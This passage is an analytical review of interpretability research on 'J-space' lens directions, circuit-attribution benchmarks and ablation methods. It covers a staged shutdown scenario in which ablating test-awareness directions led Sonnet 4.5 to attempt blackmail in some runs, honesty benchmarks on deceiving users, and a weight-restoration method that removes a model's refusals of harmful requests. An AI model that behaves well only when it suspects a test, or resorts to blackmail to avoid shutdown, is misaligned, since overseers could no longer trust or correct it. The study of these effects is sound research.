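In the test that produced the 6% figure, holding the coordinates at their normal values leaves the original concept in J-space, where it continues to favour the original answer. The test therefore shows only that the remainder rarely overrides an intact J-space signal. Testing whether the remainder could supply the answer by itself would require removing the original concept from J-space as well.

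The lens selects directions by their effect on the output rather than by how much activations vary along them, so their small share of the variance is also less surprising than it looks.

### How much of this is built into the lens?

The link to verbal report is partly true by definition, since each lens vector comes from its word's average effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some such relationship by construction. When swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction makes the model name rugby as the sport it thought of, the result mainly shows that the average derivative still predicts the effect of a larger change on a new prompt.

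The result of one variant of the experiment depends less on how the lens vector is defined. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked the model what it detected. The model reported the implanted concept in most trials, but it didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply. The definition uses an average over all later positions, which doesn't guarantee that the word will come up only when the model is asked for it.

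The reasoning results follow less directly from the definition of the lens. The vector for "ant" is calculated from derivatives of the word "ant", and that calculation does not require the layers that retrieve the number of legs to use the same vector. The definition still favours influential directions, though. Anthropic invited three commentaries on the work, collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of them, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, argue that we should expect the lens to find vectors with large internal effects, even if each vector produces them through a separate mechanism. The wide influence of lens vectors is therefore weak evidence that they belong to one shared mechanism.

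### Concepts that are present but unused

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped that language's lens vector for another's at the tokens of the question. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

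The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, but the swap changed only the answers that required naming the language or reasoning from it. A readout can therefore contain the right concept even when the model's output doesn't depend on it.

The researchers conclude that continuing a text is an automatic process that bypasses J-space. But they edited only the question, so attention heads could still have copied the language from the unchanged Spanish words in the passage.

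In a second experiment, the researchers took eleven passages with lines of roughly equal width and, at every position, swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65" when it was asked how long a line was, and from "F" to "S" when it was asked for the first letter of that number. It didn't affect where the model broke lines when it continued the text.

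In the line-breaking task, however, the readout contained almost no numbers before the swap, so there was little to exchange. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly without those numbers in J-space. The same information entered J-space when a question required it.

### Ablating ten directions at a time

To test J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active lens vectors at each position and layer. They excluded the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

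Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less at most positions. The researchers then tried fourteen tasks:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
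| Large; Sonnet 4.5 fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, two-step reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Smaller with written working than without it | School mathematics problems, answered in each of the two ways |

The mathematics result is the most informative because the problems are the same in both conditions. If J-space holds intermediate results, writing those results down should make the model depend less on J-space, as happened here. Writing out the steps may also give the model more chances to recover from an error, which would make it more robust to almost any damage.

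The division between the other tasks is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues say shallow classification, comparison or recall can solve the spared tasks, but the ablation also damaged performance on trivia questions, which require recall. Most of the spared tasks require the model to choose or copy an answer, while most of the damaged ones require it to produce new words. The lens ranks words that the model may say later as well as next, so excluding only the likely next tokens from the ablation may not protect an answer that comes several words later. Some of the damage to translation or trivia could therefore come from removing the answer.

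The researchers also ran a control with random directions over the medium range of layers. Such a control is informative only if it removes about as much from the activation as ablating the Jacobian lens directions does.

A related experiment did compare ablation with random disturbances of the same size. Three Claude models were asked to narrate their stream of consciousness. Ablating the ten strongest lens directions sharply reduced their experiential language, while the random disturbances left it near its usual level. The ablation had the same effect when the models described another person's experience. It therefore seems to affect how the models write about experience in general, and it doesn't show whether their statements about themselves describe anything real.

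### Ablating the heads that carry lens directions

J-space contents also have to move between token positions, which happens through attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues searched the weights for heads that amplify lens vectors and copy each one to an output similar to it. They called the top 1% of heads in the relevant layers "broadcast heads". They selected these heads without using any of the behaviours they later tested.

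They then set these heads' outputs to zero, and compared the results with those for five random sets of equally many heads from the same layers:

| Measurement | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Trials where the model reported an implanted concept (54% normally) | 9% | Slightly above normal |

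The effect on reports of implanted concepts was large and specific, and the model's ordinary predictions changed little. A stricter control would use heads that copy some other set of directions equally well. Butlin and his co-authors add in their commentary that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of J-space. They consider the evidence for a shared transport mechanism suggestive but inconclusive.

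### Removing the suspicion of a test

The ablation most directly relevant to safety used a staged scenario that tests whether an AI assistant will resort to blackmail. The assistant has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the lens directions of 28 such tokens at every position and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

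With the directions ablated, the model said that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. In most of the ablated runs it still refused, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

The result shows that removing these directions can lead this model to attempt blackmail in this scenario. It is weaker evidence that the model had refrained because it believed it was being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes in his commentary that the ablation may simply stop the model from writing words like "test". Since the model reasons in text before it acts, leaving out those words could change its decision, regardless of what it represented internally.

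Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unablated model never attempted blackmail, even in the 52 or so of its 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the blackmail rate seen in the ablated runs, about four of those 52 would have led to blackmail, and if the runs were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. So the ablation probably does more than stop the model from mentioning a test, though it could be disturbing something other than a belief about being tested. Ablating 28 unrelated lens directions of similar strength would help rule that out.

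A training experiment provides a better comparison. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They never asked for a reflection during the evaluations. In both the original and the trained model, they then ablated the lens vectors of words about ethics and reflection that had become more active. The evaluations were scored from 0 to 1, with lower scores indicating more honesty.

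| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Before training, ablated | After training, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Resisting instructions to deceive a user | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, the ablation left the original model's score unchanged but removed most of the trained model's improvement. On the second, it made both models less honest. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the training's benefit remained. The researchers write that the ablation reversed part of the gain, which is true of the trained model's score, but they overlook the similar damage to the original model.

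### Objections from neuroscience

Gurnee and colleagues interpret J-space through global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity store that many specialised brain processes can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers, find the parallel convincing in many respects. But they raised several objections to an early draft, and Anthropic's researchers responded with further experiments.

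One objection was that the draft didn't show "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into the workspace. In response, the researchers added the experiment with mixed country names. They found an abrupt switch between interpretations, which answers part of the objection. But the switch isn't unique to J-space, because the whole activation also switches abruptly, only somewhat less sharply than its J-space part.

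Dehaene and Naccache also thought that a capacity of about 25 concepts was too high, because most estimates put human working memory at only three or four items. Later experiments with word lists gave a much lower figure for unrelated items. When the researchers asked the model to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell moderately. Dehaene and Naccache accept that capacity is limited but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

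Their third objection is that feedback loops sustain the brain's workspace, while a transformer runs through its layers once for each token. No experiment can remove that difference, but they suggest that having successive layers and repeatedly reading the text it generates may partly make up for it.

They also proposed tests taken from research on human consciousness, and two of these became ablation experiments. In one, Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name either the implied concept or a different one from the same category. Ablating the concept's lens vector in the late workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Ablating it in the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the implied concept when asked, but when told to name a different one,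 Claude named the implied concept about five times as often as it did without ablation.

The same word's direction has different effects at different depths. Removing the early "France" vector did not make France easier for the model to avoid, which it should have done if the vector only made the model more likely to say the word.

In the other experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that ablating J-space impairs prediction of the last word when the gap is longer, but not when the two words are adjacent.

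Butlin and his co-authors accept that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A unified stream would also require shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents influence one another. The swaps support part of this, because changing an intermediate concept changes what the model computes next. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the mechanism that puts a concept into J-space. The experiments also don't test whether a system with such a structure has subjective experience.

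### An attempt to reproduce the results

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used an advance draft of the paper to repeat several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They calculated the lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
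| Reading and swapping an intermediate word in another language | Reproduced |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims reproduced and suggests that experimental error or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failures in poetry and arithmetic. Either explanation is possible, but poetry and arithmetic provided two of the clearest examples of intermediate steps in Claude, and the evidence for those steps so far comes only from Anthropic's own models.

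On the factual questions, a model might combine a general "French" direction with "capital city" to get "Paris" and with "country" to get "France". Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the capital even though the model never worked out the country first. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and contained many pairs of this kind. He finds this explanation unlikely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer. He can't rule it out for Qwen, because swapping the answer was always more effective in his own experiments.

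He also expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for readouts. If a vector only partly matches the model's direction for a concept, ablating it leaves some of the concept behind. Strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the effect of the part of the vector unrelated to the concept.

### Does resistance to steering indicate a correct answer?

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (October 2026), Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues measured how hard they had to push a model along a lens vector before its answer changed. They also tested whether answers that changed easily were more often wrong.

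For each question, they read the top lens word at each of the last ten layers, just before the answer, and chose the word that came up most often. They then added its lens vector v to the activation at all ten layers:

h′ = h + α (‖h‖/‖v‖) v

The scaling makes α the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. An α of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as the activation, and a negative α pushes away from the word. The size of α was increased in steps of 0.01, up to 0.50 in both directions, until the meaning of the answer changed. The smallest size that changed the meaning is the "causal robustness margin".

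Correct answers had larger average margins than wrong ones for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on all five sets of questions. For Llama on trivia questions, the averages were 0.151 and 0.047. However, the margin was only moderately successful at detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75. It did worst for one model on medical questions and on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where the AUROC was below 0.58 for all three models. When a model has firmly learned a falsehood, a stable answer does not indicate a correct one.

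Komanduri and colleagues interpret a small margin as a sign that the mechanism that produces the answer is fragile. The choice of layers suggests a simpler explanation for some of the effect. The last ten layers make up between a fifth and just over a third of these models and include the final ones, where lens vectors mostly represent the next token. Pushing away from the top word in those final layers is close to lowering its logit directly, so the margin may largely measure the gap between that word's logit and the next highest.

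The margin correlates with ordinary measures of confidence, such as how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, but the correlation's strength varies widely between models and datasets. Repeating the test with earlier layers, and with random vectors of the same length, would show how much the margin depends on the concept the lens identified.

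## How well do these measures recover a known answer?

Ablation and derivative methods rank the components of any network, even one with random weights, so a neat ranking is not evidence that the method works. Researchers check the rankings by running the method on a network they built to contain a known circuit, comparing a fast estimate with the result of the exact intervention it approximates, or using the scores to predict the effect of ablating many components together.

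Path-integrated gradients do well on most of these tests, while exact patching does surprisingly badly on some. Matryoshka attribution has the highest benchmark score, but much of its lead comes from a metric with no upper limit.

### Networks built around a known circuit

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know which components run the program because the compiler put them there. Miller and colleagues' network for computing the share of "x" characters came from Tracr. Compiled weights do not look much like trained ones, so InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses gradient descent to train chosen components to perform assigned roles and to stop the others from affecting the output.

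In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer in this way on a simplified circuit for the name task. The transformer has six layers of four heads each and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They used AUROC to score how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Path-integrated gradients, blending each component's output | 0.81 |
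| Attribution patching with mean, optimal or counterfactual values | 0.78, 0.77 or 0.73 |
| Li and Janson's mask learning | 0.74 |
| Path-integrated gradients, blending the prompts | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

Random scores should give an average AUROC of 0.5 but averaged 0.44 over three tries, so gaps of a few hundredths between methods mean little. Exact patching scored 0.28, much worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran it on too few examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each connection in isolation. Neither explanation fits well, because too few examples would push the AUROC towards 0.5, and attribution patching also treats connections in isolation. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.72, so a sign mismatch could be responsible.

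Networks of this kind can't show how well a method handles redundancy outside the circuit. Training has suppressed all the other components, so no backup heads can take over after an ablation. A method could recover this circuit perfectly and still miss the backup name mover heads in GPT-2.

### Predicting the effect of many ablations

Ordinary trained networks come without an answer key, but a researcher can still predict the result of an experiment and then run it. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this for combined ablations. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), gives each component a weight w and predicts

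output after an ablation ≈ b + sum of w over the components left intact

where b is a constant. To find the weights for one image, they set a random 5% or 10% of an image classifier's components to zero, recorded the output, and repeated this tens of thousands of times. Linear regression then gave the weights that best fit the results. The output metric was the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.

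The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs for new random ablations of the same size. The other methods predict the effect of a combined ablation by adding up their scores.

| Network | Components | Ablations used by COAR | Conductance | Gradient estimate | Single ablations | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
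| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Conductance probably fails because it measures how a change in the input flows through a unit, which can be quite different from the effect of zeroing the unit's weights. Single ablations do better, but adding up their effects ignores interactions between units.

Regression improves on single ablations in the "or" network, min(1, a + b). Ablating either component alone has no effect, so single ablations predict no drop when both are ablated. If we instead ablate each component independently with probability 0.1, the regression weight of a is its average effect over the states of b. That effect is 0 when b is intact, which happens nine times out of ten, and 1 when b is ablated, so the weight is 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.9 in the "and" network. Regression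 therefore detects some of the redundancy and still distinguishes the two networks, which path integration from zero did not. However, it predicts the effect of the joint ablation poorly, giving drops of 0.2 and 1.8 when the true drop is 1 in both networks.

The comparison also favours COAR because Shah and colleagues fitted it to the same kind of ablation used in the test. COAR needed 50,000 runs per image for ResNet-18, while single ablations need 2,306. When they ablated 10% of ResNet-50 instead of the 5% used for fitting, COAR's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48, though the correlation for single ablations fell further, from 0.34 to 0.10. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so predictions that were all half the true size would still get a perfect score.

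Random ablations rarely remove a whole group of redundant components. Ablating a random 5% of components would remove all three name movers in GPT-2 about once in 8,000 tries. A method can therefore predict the effects of random ablations well without being able to predict the effect of removing such a group.

### Scoring circuits in language models

The circuit track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also tests combined ablations, but it keeps the connections that a method ranks as most important and ablates the rest. It replaces the ablated connections' activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, easy multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some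 of the test data are secret, which makes it harder to tune a method to them.

For a circuit C in the full model N, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and summarise the curve in two ways:

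- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

If f stays at 0 until the circuit has half the connections and then rises in a straight line to 1, the CPR is 0.25 and the CMD is 0.75. Random rankings get almost exactly these scores on GPT-2. A method whose circuits have f = 2 at nearly every size would get an excellent CPR of about 2 but a CMD of about 1, which is worse than the CMD of random rankings.

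The table gives both scores for the three combinations of task and model on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method.

| Method | Names, GPT-2: CMD / CPR | Names, Qwen: CMD / CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen: CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
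| Path-integrated, blended prompts | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Path-integrated, blended outputs | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 |

Hanna and colleagues' version of path integration, which blends the prompts, did best on average across the tasks. Mask learning kept the CPR close to 1 because it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour rather than to make the right answer as likely as possible. Information flow routes score a connection by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, without any intervention. They usually beat random scores but not the causal methods.

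The replacement value had a large effect on attribution patching in GPT-2. On the name task, the CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do best because the evaluation also uses them. In the network with the known circuit, means and optimal constants did slightly better. The large advantage of counterfactual values on GPT-2 may therefore come mostly from using the same ablation to find the circuit and to test it.

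### Is exact patching a good reference?

Exact patching is the usual standard for judging gradient estimates, but on the name task in Qwen it got a CMD of 0.49, while the path-integrated methods got 0.01 and 0.02. The small number of examples may explain part of this difference. Exact patching also measures the effect of changing one connection while all the others stay normal, whereas the circuit test changes thousands at once. Path-integrated gradients include states in which everything is partly replaced, so they may be closer to the test's conditions.

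An estimate that agreed perfectly with exact patching would inherit all its faults, such as underrating components whose loss later ones repair.

Patching can go in either direction, so there are two exact effects that could serve as the reference. In their test of Matryoshka attribution, Arora and colleagues ranked whole heads and MLP blocks by each effect, on 12 combinations of task and model. Circuits from noising, which copies a corrupted value into a clean run, had an average CPR of about 1.14. Circuits from denoising, which copies a clean value into a corrupted run, averaged about 0.28, almost the same as random circuits at 0.27. Integrated gradients with ten steps averaged about 1.29, higher than either exact method.

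The "and" network may explain why denoising does so badly. When both a and b are missing, restoring only one of them leaves the output at 0, so each looks unimportant. If a language model's output depends on many components together, restoring any one of them in a corrupted run may have very little effect.

### Later submissions and the search for variables

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from attribution patching, the two path-integrated methods and a mask-learning method. This gave a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen. On the private test data, Mueller and colleagues had measured 2.39 for exact patching in GPT-2 and 1.73 for the best path-integrated method in Qwen, so the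 improvements are modest. They look larger in the competition's tables, where the older methods' scores are labelled as private but match those for the public test data.

Another team recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose sign kept changing. Their circuits had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of nine combinations of task and model. On the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best one depends on the metric.

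The task in the benchmark's second track is to find where a model represents a particular variable. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, such as addition with a carry, and proposes which part of an activation holds the carry. To test this for 17 + 25, they replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

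Distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions to make these swaps work, usually did best. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, it averaged 77% across layers in Llama, compared with 66% for selected neurons, 58% for selected sparse autoencoder features, and 46% for the whole activation. For the carry, distributed alignment search averaged 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. A low score can mean that the method failed to find the variable, or that the model doesn't add numbers this way.

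High scores can also be misleading. In the competition, one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search and raised its score for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to about 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find a variable that the model doesn't have. The simpler of the team's two functions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is weak evidence that this didn't happen here.

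### Matryoshka attribution

Arora and colleagues' method of learning scores by gradient descent, which they introduced in September 2026 as Matryoshka attribution, trains on the kind of combined intervention that the circuit track uses. For a circuit of size k, a component with score s keeps a share α of its normal value, and the rest comes from the counterfactual prompt:

α = σ(s + c), with c chosen so that all the α add up to k

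where σ is the sigmoid function. With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a circuit of size 1 gives shares of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a circuit of size 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every share rises with k, so the circuits fit inside one another like Russian dolls. For the benchmark, Arora and colleagues trained the scores to increase the logit difference, varying k so that one run covers all circuit sizes. Older mask-learning methods need a separate training run for each circuit size, plus a penalty to keep the circuit small.

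The table gives averages on the validation data. On the benchmark's secret test data, the version for connections averaged a CPR of 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. Compactness, Arora and colleagues' own metric, is the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the right answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | Heads and MLPs: CPR | Heads and MLPs: compactness | Connections: CPR |
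|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| Older mask learning, version with the highest CPR | 1.48 | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.59 |

Arora and colleagues introduced compactness to address two flaws they see in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. CPR also depends mostly on large circuits, since those with more than half the connections cover half of the area. For heads and MLPs, Matryoshka attribution scores about the same as integrated gradients on compactness, so most of its lead in CPR comes from larger logit differences in favor of the right answer, rather than from using fewer components to reach it.

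The connection scores are even further from describing the original model. On the name task in GPT-2, the CPR was 10.59, so the circuits' logit difference averaged more than ten times the full model's. Their CMD must be at least 9.59, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking, because the area between a curve and 1 can't be smaller than the difference between the curve's average and 1. These circuits seem to favour connections that promote the right answer and leave out those that normally suppress it. That is useful for finding what helps the model, but training to match the full model's output would be better for explaining it.

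For several arithmetic tasks in Llama, the method gave high ranks to two attention heads that other researchers had already identified, which offers some independent support for it.

Arora and colleagues also applied Matryoshka attribution to weights, to find which fine-tuning changes cause Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. They trained the scores on ratings of the model's answers, then returned the highest-ranked 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning. On a separate set of harmful requests, the harm score rose from 27.1 to 99.3, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Restoring these weights is sufficient to remove most refusals, though a different 1% might work too. A version of integrated gradients, also limited to 1% of the weights, raised the harm score to 95.8 but reduced the model's score for following instructions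 from 74.7 to 47.5, compared with 71.7 for Matryoshka attribution.

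## Does a measured effect explain the behaviour?

Arora and colleagues removed most of Llama's refusals by restoring 1% of its weights, but this doesn't show how those weights lead the model to refuse. Many ablation results leave the same question open. The effect is real and correctly measured, but the obvious explanation for it may be wrong.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to an accurate simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each with no player.

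They ablated a transistor by forcing it into its "on" state, then checked whether the processor got far enough to draw the game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated total.)

Jonas and Kording argue that calling some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors" would be grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. Presumably the startup code of one game uses an operation that the other two don't need before their first frame. A fourth game might need it too, so the label "specific to Donkey Kong" describes the three programs more than the transistor.

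The null results are also hard to interpret. A transistor that matters only for keeping score would look unnecessary, because the test ends at the first frame. A transistor that is always on during startup would also look unnecessary, because forcing it on changes nothing.

A more useful experiment would control the inputs of a small group of transistors. If a group outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, it computes "and" in every game. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes working up in this way from single transistors to gates and then to adders. He adds that this is harder in a brain because nobody knows what its modules are. Neural network researchers have the same difficulty.

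Ablating larger parts gives more sensible results, but it still doesn't show how those parts work. In Brown's fable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist tests a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with a faulty display all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, and a repair shop could use that result, but she doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

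### Would a better hypothesis have helped?

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object that the microprocessor study never tested a hypothesis about what the processor has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first work out how the game moves objects on the screen, changes the score and responds to the joystick, and then look for the parts of the chip that do these things. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that more data or better analysis would have helped without that first step.

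Their best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that nerve paths of different lengths delay the signals from the two ears, and that certain cells respond only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the cell whose left path adds 0.1 milliseconds responds, so the position of the active cell indicates the sound's direction. Later experiments on owls largely confirmed this, but gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Researchers could learn what to look for by analysing the task, but they had to look inside each animal to find out which algorithm it used.

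Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They write that their lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the processor ran, and that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Their result is therefore an argument against ablating parts without a hypothesis, rather than against ablation in general.

Krakauer and colleagues also warn about verbs such as "mediates", "underlies" and "is involved in". The sentence "this head is involved in choosing the name" only restates the finding that ablating the head changes the choice, even though it sounds like an explanation.

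### A patch that works through an unused direction

A hypothesis doesn't protect a researcher if the intervention itself creates the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a small example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their network turns an input x into three numbers, here called d, m and s, and computes

output = 0·d + 2·m + 1·s, with d = x, m = 0 and s = x

The output is always x. Only s carries the input to the output. The number d also carries the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The output does depend on m, but m is 0 on every input.

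Suppose we run the network on x = 0 and patch in values from a run on x = 2. Patching along a direction copies only the activation's coordinate along that direction. In the plane of d and m, the activation is (0, 0) for x = 0 and (2, 0) for x = 2. Their coordinates along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 are 0 and √2, so patching along the diagonal moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| Direction patched | d, m, s afterwards | Output |
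|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| d | 2, 0, 0 | 0 |
| m | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal of d and m | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| s | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |

Patching along the diagonal changes the output to exactly what the network gives for x = 2, even though neither d nor m carries the input to the output in a normal run. The patch uses the difference in d to move m, which no real input moves, so it works through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. A researcher could wrongly conclude from the matching output that the diagonal carries the input to the output.

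Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers, mainly by signalling which of the two name positions to avoid. They used distributed alignment search to train two directions that carry this signal, one in the MLP of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found this MLP unimportant. They patched each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. At 100%, the right name's logit is on average no higher than the wrong name's, and above 100% the wrong name's logit tends to be higher.

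| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's last matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later part of the model, so the researchers instead used the directions that don't affect the name movers' queries.

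If a direction carries the signal by itself, removing the ignored part of that direction should make no difference. For the MLP direction, removing it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP, which copies everything the layer computes about the order of the names, slightly helped the model. After replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, the researchers could also find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. The residual stream direction passed both checks.

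Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new prompts with different names, objects, places and templates, but this did not expose the problem. A misleading direction can generalise well because the relation between d and m is the same on every input.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" for these directions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think the directions reflect how a network spreads information over many units, and that a good method should find them.

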